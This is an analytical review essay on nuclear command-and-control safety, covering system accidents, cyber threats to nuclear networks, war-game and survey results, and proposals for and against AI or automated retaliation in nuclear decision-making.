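Hayes and colleagues write that a catastrophe can occur even if no component fails. The idea comes from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the workshop paper *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019) argues that accidents in modern systems are just as likely to come from flaws in the overall design as from the component failures that traditional safety analysis looks for.

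One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed when its engines shut down too early. Its landing legs produced a brief, normal signal as they unfolded during the descent. The software engineers had been told that such a signal would indicate touchdown, so the software switched the engines off. The legs and the software both met their specifications, but the designers had overlooked how they would interact.

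In another case, a US Navy pilot tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front, as the test required. An antenna was in the dummy's path, so the software applied a rule for substituting a missile in a better position and fired a live one. Apparently nobody involved knew about the rule.

Leveson also describes a problem that analysts found when they applied her method to American missile defence. Because the real design is secret, she gives a fictional version. A computer enables the launch station if an operator has released the weapons and the system is tracking at least one active target. The operators can choose among several rules for when a target stops being active. If they switch off all the rules, old targets stay active forever. One mistaken command could then enable a launch when there is no threat, even though the equipment is working as intended.

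More reliable parts do not prevent such accidents, and engineers cannot test every combination of events in advance. Leveson therefore wants designers to remove unnecessary complexity and analyse interactions from the start. She credits the past safety of nuclear weapons largely to simple mechanical devices and to designers who kept software out of critical functions. She accepts that this will no longer be possible. She praises the Space Shuttle's software, which was complex for its time but had very few errors in flight. Its developers wrote detailed requirements before any code.

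She is stricter about AI, which she wants to keep out of NC3 because she thinks nobody can show that it is trustworthy. She gives little support for this claim. Her argument is strongest for software that affects a launch decision, and weaker for uses such as maintenance planning, where people have time to check the results.

### The terminal that missed its messages

Hayes and colleagues' main example of harmful complexity is the FAB-T, or Family of Advanced Beyond Line-of-Sight Terminals. The US military wanted it to give commanders protected satellite communications for both nuclear and conventional operations, including from aircraft. Developers wrote 1.3 million lines of code for it between 2002 and 2010, and Pentagon reviewers noted over a hundred anomaly reports. An evaluation published in January 2016 found that software problems had prevented the terminals from receiving emergency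 action messages, which carry orders to nuclear forces. Other messages arrived corrupted.

The amount of code is weak evidence by itself. Leveson says a modern car has more than 100 million lines, while the most modern military aircraft have perhaps 15 to 20 million. The missed messages are much better evidence, since receiving them was an essential function of the terminal. But the evaluators found the fault, as they were meant to, and Hayes and colleagues do not describe any failure in an actual emergency. The case therefore supports their more specific warning about trying to provide every function to every user with the same equipment.

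One workshop participant countered that engineers could build radically simpler systems through which a president could still command nuclear forces during a nuclear attack. The idea "seized the attention of many participants". Hayes and colleagues give no design or cost for such a system, and they admit that each country would still have to define what simplicity means. By Press's reasoning, such a system would be much better suited to a state that wants only to retaliate than to one that plans for a limited nuclear war.

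### Why cyber attacks stay secret

Complexity also gives intruders more places to hide. Hayes and colleagues warn that compromised software could report a launch that never happened, mischaracterise a real attack, disrupt launch systems or make weapons fail. They describe these effects only in general terms and add that badly designed software could cause them without an intruder.

Many participants were deeply worried about cyber threats to nuclear command, a subject they were not comfortable with. Few security officials in Washington understood it well. Secrecy makes this worse, because the specialists who plan cyber attacks and those who defend against them cannot always see each other's information. A defender may therefore not know about a weakness that colleagues have already learned to exploit in someone else's system.

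Ryabikhin is more confident about Russia's nuclear command network, which he writes is safe from cyber attack because it is isolated from the internet, but he describes the country's early warning system as "quite open". Hayes and colleagues caution that even isolated systems remain at risk. Even a secure command network does not help much if it delivers a false warning. Some participants wanted engineers to assume that intruders are already inside. Leveson would design systems so that an intruder could do no harm, and she points out that the same safeguards would protect against an operator's mistake.

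In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, Lindsay (2019) explains why cyber attacks fit badly with nuclear deterrence. To deter anyone with its missiles, a state has to show that it has them, and it can do so without making them less dangerous. But if it reveals a secret way into an enemy's command network, the enemy can close it. Lindsay calls this the cyber commitment problem.

In the scenario Lindsay considers most dangerous, one state has secretly disabled its rival's ability to launch. It now expects to do well in a war and sees little reason to compromise. The rival still believes it can retaliate, so it has no reason to back down either. The attacker could correct this belief only by revealing the intrusion, which would destroy its advantage. Two governments that would have settled if they had known the same facts may each decide to risk war. Lindsay considers this so dangerous because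 it can happen without either government panicking or making an error of reasoning.

Even entering a rival's network only to learn whether its weapons work can be dangerous, because the rival cannot easily tell this spying from preparation for an attack. Lindsay lists 21 ways cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation, most of which involve confusion, misperception or some other mistake. He judges only four plausible, and the rest need more assumptions.

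Lindsay also stresses that NC3 is hard to attack. Attackers need detailed intelligence about the equipment and the people who use it, and they must rehearse the operation and then monitor it without being discovered. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment, took years to prepare, and Lindsay expects an attack on a working nuclear command system to be harder. He thinks other nuclear-armed states are the likeliest attackers, since they would want a fallback if the intrusion failed. The risk is greatest where a state with a small arsenal and weak cyber defences faces a much stronger cyber power, as North Korea faces the United States. He considers all the scenarios very unlikely, but nuclear war would be so destructive that even a small increase in risk is important.

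### A war game with 115 teams

Researchers have no public record of such attacks against which to test these arguments. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) instead ran a war game with 580 players in 115 teams, at military colleges, universities and other places in several countries. Each team acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces.

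The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. One group had an "exploit", a secret means of cutting off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Another had a "vulnerability", which meant the neighbour could do the same to them. A third had both, and the fourth had neither. The instructions described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly identical terms, with a high chance of success but an uncertain duration.

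| What the team had | Went on nuclear alert, first scenario | Used its exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | None |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | None |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only teams with an exploit used them in the second. Knowing about a vulnerability mostly made players more cautious, because they doubted their own weapons would work. In teams with only a vulnerability, 60% of players in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the vulnerability had encouraged nuclear restraint.

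The exploit had the opposite effect. Many players saw it as a covert and less escalatory option, and used it alongside plans for air strikes or other attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces. They were very confident in it despite the warnings about its duration. In the second scenario, just over 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway.

Some teams responded to their vulnerability by letting junior commanders launch nuclear weapons or by automating retaliation. One told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the neighbour had successfully attacked only its NC3. Under such an order, a software fault that looked like a cyber attack could start a nuclear war.

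In the game, players' confidence in their own hacking led more directly to nuclear use than the fear of being hacked, which Hayes and colleagues emphasize. This fits Lindsay's concern about attackers who overestimate their advantage. The game did not test his bargaining argument, because no opposing team replied.

The result is also a limited guide to real crises. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit far more powerful than a real one is likely to be. If the groups were of similar size, 21% was only about six teams. Vulnerable teams knew they might lose control of their weapons, but none faced Press's scenario of having to decide after days of bombing.

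Schneider and colleagues recommend networks with fewer central hubs and more routes between commanders, so that no attacker can be sure of disabling them. The extra routes would make a successful attack harder, but they would also create more of the interactions that Leveson says cause accidents.

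## What has come of the report since 2019?

Hayes and colleagues called for rapid follow-up because governments were already making choices that would shape their nuclear forces for decades. Most of their proposals needed rival states to cooperate, which has become harder since 2019. Researchers, including one of the report's four authors, have continued to pursue several of the ideas, but there is little sign that governments have acted on them.

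### Proposals for rival governments

Peter Hayes listed most of the proposals in his opening talk, but he called them only "possibilities" and named no government that would take any of them up. Besides the common vocabulary, better hotlines and code of conduct, he suggested an archive of documents in their original languages and independent sources of information on the status of nuclear weapons. Participants also discussed sharing safety locks, and the report adds that states might come to rely less on launch under attack.

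The workshop's participants wanted regular contact between presidents, defence officials and the commanders of nuclear forces, so that each side could interpret confusing reports better in a crisis. They thought the near collapse of working-level contacts between the United States and Russia was especially dangerous. One of the workshop's conveners, Technology for Global Security (now the Institute for Security and Technology), has kept working on the problem through a crisis-communication project called CATALINK, though this does not mean that any government has adopted its solution.

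Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) also discussed hotlines in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, a study of ways to reduce the risks of AI in nuclear command. The US State Department sponsored the study, and Philip Reiner, who co-wrote the 2019 report, was one of its four authors. Their examples ranged from an ambassador's WhatsApp message to a line connecting the American, Russian and Chinese presidents.

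Hayes and colleagues thought American technology for preventing accidental or mistaken use of nuclear weapons was a logical place to start sharing, and suggested making it less secret. But according to participants, the United States had tried and failed to share permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union and later Russia, and Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 had ended even the discussion. The United States had turned down a Chinese request for help with modernising NC3, and Pakistan had rejected an offer of help because an exchange might reveal how its weapons were designed. People also disagreed about whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed such help at all.

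Wehsener and colleagues found the same problem with software. Participants in their project thought that sharing methods for testing AI could make every country's systems more reliable, but that sharing too much would help an adversary improve its own systems.

The need for a common vocabulary also exists within a single country. Wehsener and colleagues found that AI researchers and policymakers used the same words to mean different things. Researchers used "explainability" to mean technical methods for showing how a model reaches its results, while policymakers often meant that an expert could describe those results to them. In a crisis, an official who is assured that a model is explainable in the researchers' sense could easily expect an expert to be able to describe its results.

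The Nautilus Institute already had part of an archive, since its website hosts documents that researchers obtained under freedom-of-information law. One of them concerns August 1976, when a dispute over trimming a poplar tree in Korea's demilitarised zone led the United States to move nuclear forces and bombers. General Richard Stilwell had advance authority to target North Korean barracks if the North interfered with the trimming. Hayes and colleagues write that studies of near misses never list this episode, which is a good reason to have an archive. Still, a collection on one institute's website falls well short of the shared, multilingual reading room they wanted.

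Governments have not agreed on a code of conduct for NC3. Wehsener and colleagues saw considerable obstacles even to an arms control regime for AI, partly because states were unsure what they would be giving up. China and Russia had largely avoided discussing the risks.

The hope of relying less on launch under attack has fared worst, because China has moved towards the practice. Participants at Stanford wanted technical measures to give leaders more time, so that the decision would be less like a "multiple choice" test and more like an essay. Four years later, Wehsener and colleagues' participants also insisted that any AI in NC3 should give leaders more time to check for false alarms.

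Existing safeguards have also weakened. Hayes and colleagues warned that the United States and Russia's promise not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites would lapse if the two countries abandoned their strategic arms treaties. New START, the last of those treaties, has since expired. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) blame Russia for most of the weakening.

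### Who cites the report, and for what

Judging by three later reference lists, researchers seem to have found the signed workshop papers more useful than the report. Wehsener and colleagues cite the report once, as the first entry in a footnote listing work on how AI might support nuclear deterrence, and attribute no particular finding to it. They cite at least twelve of the 29 workshop papers, including John Harvey's on American nuclear command, and rely on several for their country profiles. They also correctly distinguish the two French military chiefs whose titles the 2019 report confuses.

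This is weak evidence of influence, because Reiner helped write both publications and his institute also published the papers. Jacquelyn Schneider, who led the war game with 115 teams, provides a more independent case. Her *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) cites three workshop papers as background but does not cite the report. It cites Jeffrey Larsen's paper for American digital modernisation, Harvey's for communications, and Lindsay's as an example of the fear that cyber operations could cause inadvertent escalation. Her main argument does not depend on these papers.

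That argument does bear on the report's call for simpler systems. Schneider classifies networks by whether they depend on a few large hubs or many small ones, and by whether nuclear and conventional forces share them. An attacker can be most confident of disabling a few hubs that serve only nuclear forces, so this design creates the strongest incentive for a deliberate first strike. If conventional forces use the same few hubs, inadvertent escalation becomes the main danger. Accidents are more likely when the two forces share many small hubs. Networks with many small hubs and separate forces are the most resilient, but also the most expensive and least efficient.

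Some participants at Stanford wanted American systems to be more dispersed and less shared, which fits the most resilient of these designs. But they also liked radically simpler systems, and the simplest network has a single hub. Simplification alone could therefore make a first strike more tempting. Schneider derives her claims from network theory and applies them to the known features of nuclear forces, but she does not test them against past crises.

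The third list is in *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), a study of automated nuclear threats. It does not include the report, but it does include an article co-written by someone the report lists as the author of a workshop paper.

### An American dead hand

That person was Curtis McGiffin, who was due to write on next-generation NC3. In the 2019 article *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Adam Lowther and McGiffin argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones were leaving leaders too little time to respond, and that a first strike might destroy the American command system before the president could order retaliation. They concluded that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They have since made the argument again in a second article.

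Reiner and Alexa Wehsener published a more limited case for AI in November 2019, in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*. Wehsener and colleagues later cited it to support the point that American decision support used AI to process and present information but did not automate the decision. They also mentioned that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, a former head of the Pentagon's AI centre, had said publicly that the United States would not have a dead hand run by AI.

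Lowther and McGiffin had identified a real problem, since a state cannot retaliate if it cannot send the order. But more robust communications would also address it, without giving a machine the power to start a nuclear war by mistake.

Schwartz and Horowitz describe two Soviet cases that show how automation could go wrong. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet warning system reported an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a computer error and did not pass the warning up the chain of command. If a machine had controlled the response, or if Petrov had trusted the warning system, the error might not have stopped there.

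The other case was a Soviet computer program called VRYAN, which estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it selected information that tended to confirm their belief in American aggression, and its biased results contributed to a nuclear scare the same year. Modern AI can process far more data, but it still has almost no real examples of nuclear war to learn from.

### Testing an automated threat

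The dead hand that Lowther and McGiffin proposed would retaliate after an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether an aggressor could also use automation to make its victims' allies back down.

They compare nuclear threats to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader's threat to start a nuclear war may be hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. Handing the decision to a machine, like throwing out the steering wheel, could make the threat more believable.

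To test this, the researchers surveyed people in Britain about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version of the story, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, but did not mention nuclear weapons. In the next, he threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO attacked his forces with missiles or strike aircraft. This threat had two forms: either people kept control of the launch, or an AI system would fire automatically when Russian sensors detected the attack. In both forms, the story said that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order.

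The first study, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the general public, about half of whom read each form of the nuclear threat. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060. It left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, because that wording might have exaggerated the effect of automation. In October 2024 the researchers surveyed 117 members of Parliament, who each read both forms in random order.

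Explicit nuclear threats were more effective than the vague warning with both the public and the MPs. In the first study, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied Putin rose from 35% to 56%. Support for defying him fell from 54% to 45%. The extra effect of automation was less consistent:

| Automated threat compared with a human-controlled one | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
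|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Opposition to defying the threat | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

The MPs' answers are the most relevant to policy and the hardest to interpret. On average, they gave almost the same chance of nuclear use under human control (38.5%) as under automation (39.1%). Yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. On the full seven-point scale, their opposition to defying it was only 0.18 points higher.

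Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. The MPs may also have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better public excuse for backing down. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither.

Respondents also knew from the story that the automatic system was on, whereas a real aggressor would have to work out whether its rival had given up control or kept a hidden way to cancel the launch. The authors accept that this uncertainty could weaken the threat.

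Threats also had drawbacks for the country that made them. Explicit nuclear threats made the public more afraid of Russia, more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. Automating the threat did not significantly add to these reactions.

In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz introduce the study by writing that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. This summary does not fully fit the MPs, who did not find the automated threat significantly more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz are right that a reckless government might be tempted by automation, and they firmly advise against it. Their results do not show that a defensive dead hand would make the United States safer.

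### Human and machine advice

Wehsener and colleagues studied the more immediate prospect of AI that advises people. They ran a table-top exercise in which players, including AI researchers and policy specialists, acted as national security advisers during a crisis among four fictional countries. AI's role grew during the exercise, from supplying warning data to combining several streams of data, advising on decisions and finally helping to choose targets. The players also had to respond to an adversary's adoption of similar systems and to attacks on their own.

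The players had more confidence in advice from people than from machines. Some said that officials had learned how much to doubt human intelligence but not when to doubt an algorithm. Others replied that people probably overestimate the accuracy of human intelligence. The researchers did not measure the gap and recommended further study.

The players' reactions also depended on what a system was for. They had few objections to CasX, a fictional program meant to reduce casualties, but DialY, which analysed the risk of escalation, was far more controversial. Some players were willing to leave AI systems running during the crisis to see how well they performed, but not to act on the results. One technical expert asked whether an algorithm's output would be treated as an idea to check or as a confirmed finding. A program could be fairly safe if people checked its output but dangerous if they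 took it as confirmed.

Distrust may not be a lasting safeguard. Participants also worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too much, and Wehsener and colleagues thought greater familiarity might eventually overcome the players' doubts. An official who distrusts a system for the wrong reasons may also ignore it when it is right.

### AI and human control in 2026

In 2019, Hayes and colleagues considered machine learning largely untested and expected people to remain involved. Their prediction about people has held up better than their description of the technology. Machine learning is now in everyday use in many fields, and Schneider describes it as part of how advanced militaries process data from their many sensors. Losing one satellite or radar matters less if software can combine what the others detect.

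The same software creates a different weakness. Sensors send their data to a small number of processing centres, where an intruder could alter it without shutting anything down. Operators who do not understand the algorithm might then stop trusting any of its output. Schneider considers such attacks more likely than the destruction of a command centre, and more dangerous, because they could lead frightened operators to use nuclear weapons by mistake.

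Outsiders still know little about how far each country has gone. Wehsener and colleagues could not establish how much machine learning contributed to early warning in the various nuclear-armed states, and they found almost nothing to report on France or Britain because of both countries' secrecy. In August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz still treated fully automated launch as a future possibility.

Schwartz and Horowitz write that China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have made policy commitments to limit AI and automation in NC3. They do not list Russia, which inherited the Perimeter system. At their last meeting, in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

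Such promises do little to change the warning system. A president could keep full control of the decision and still order a launch because software had mistaken a harmless event for an attack.
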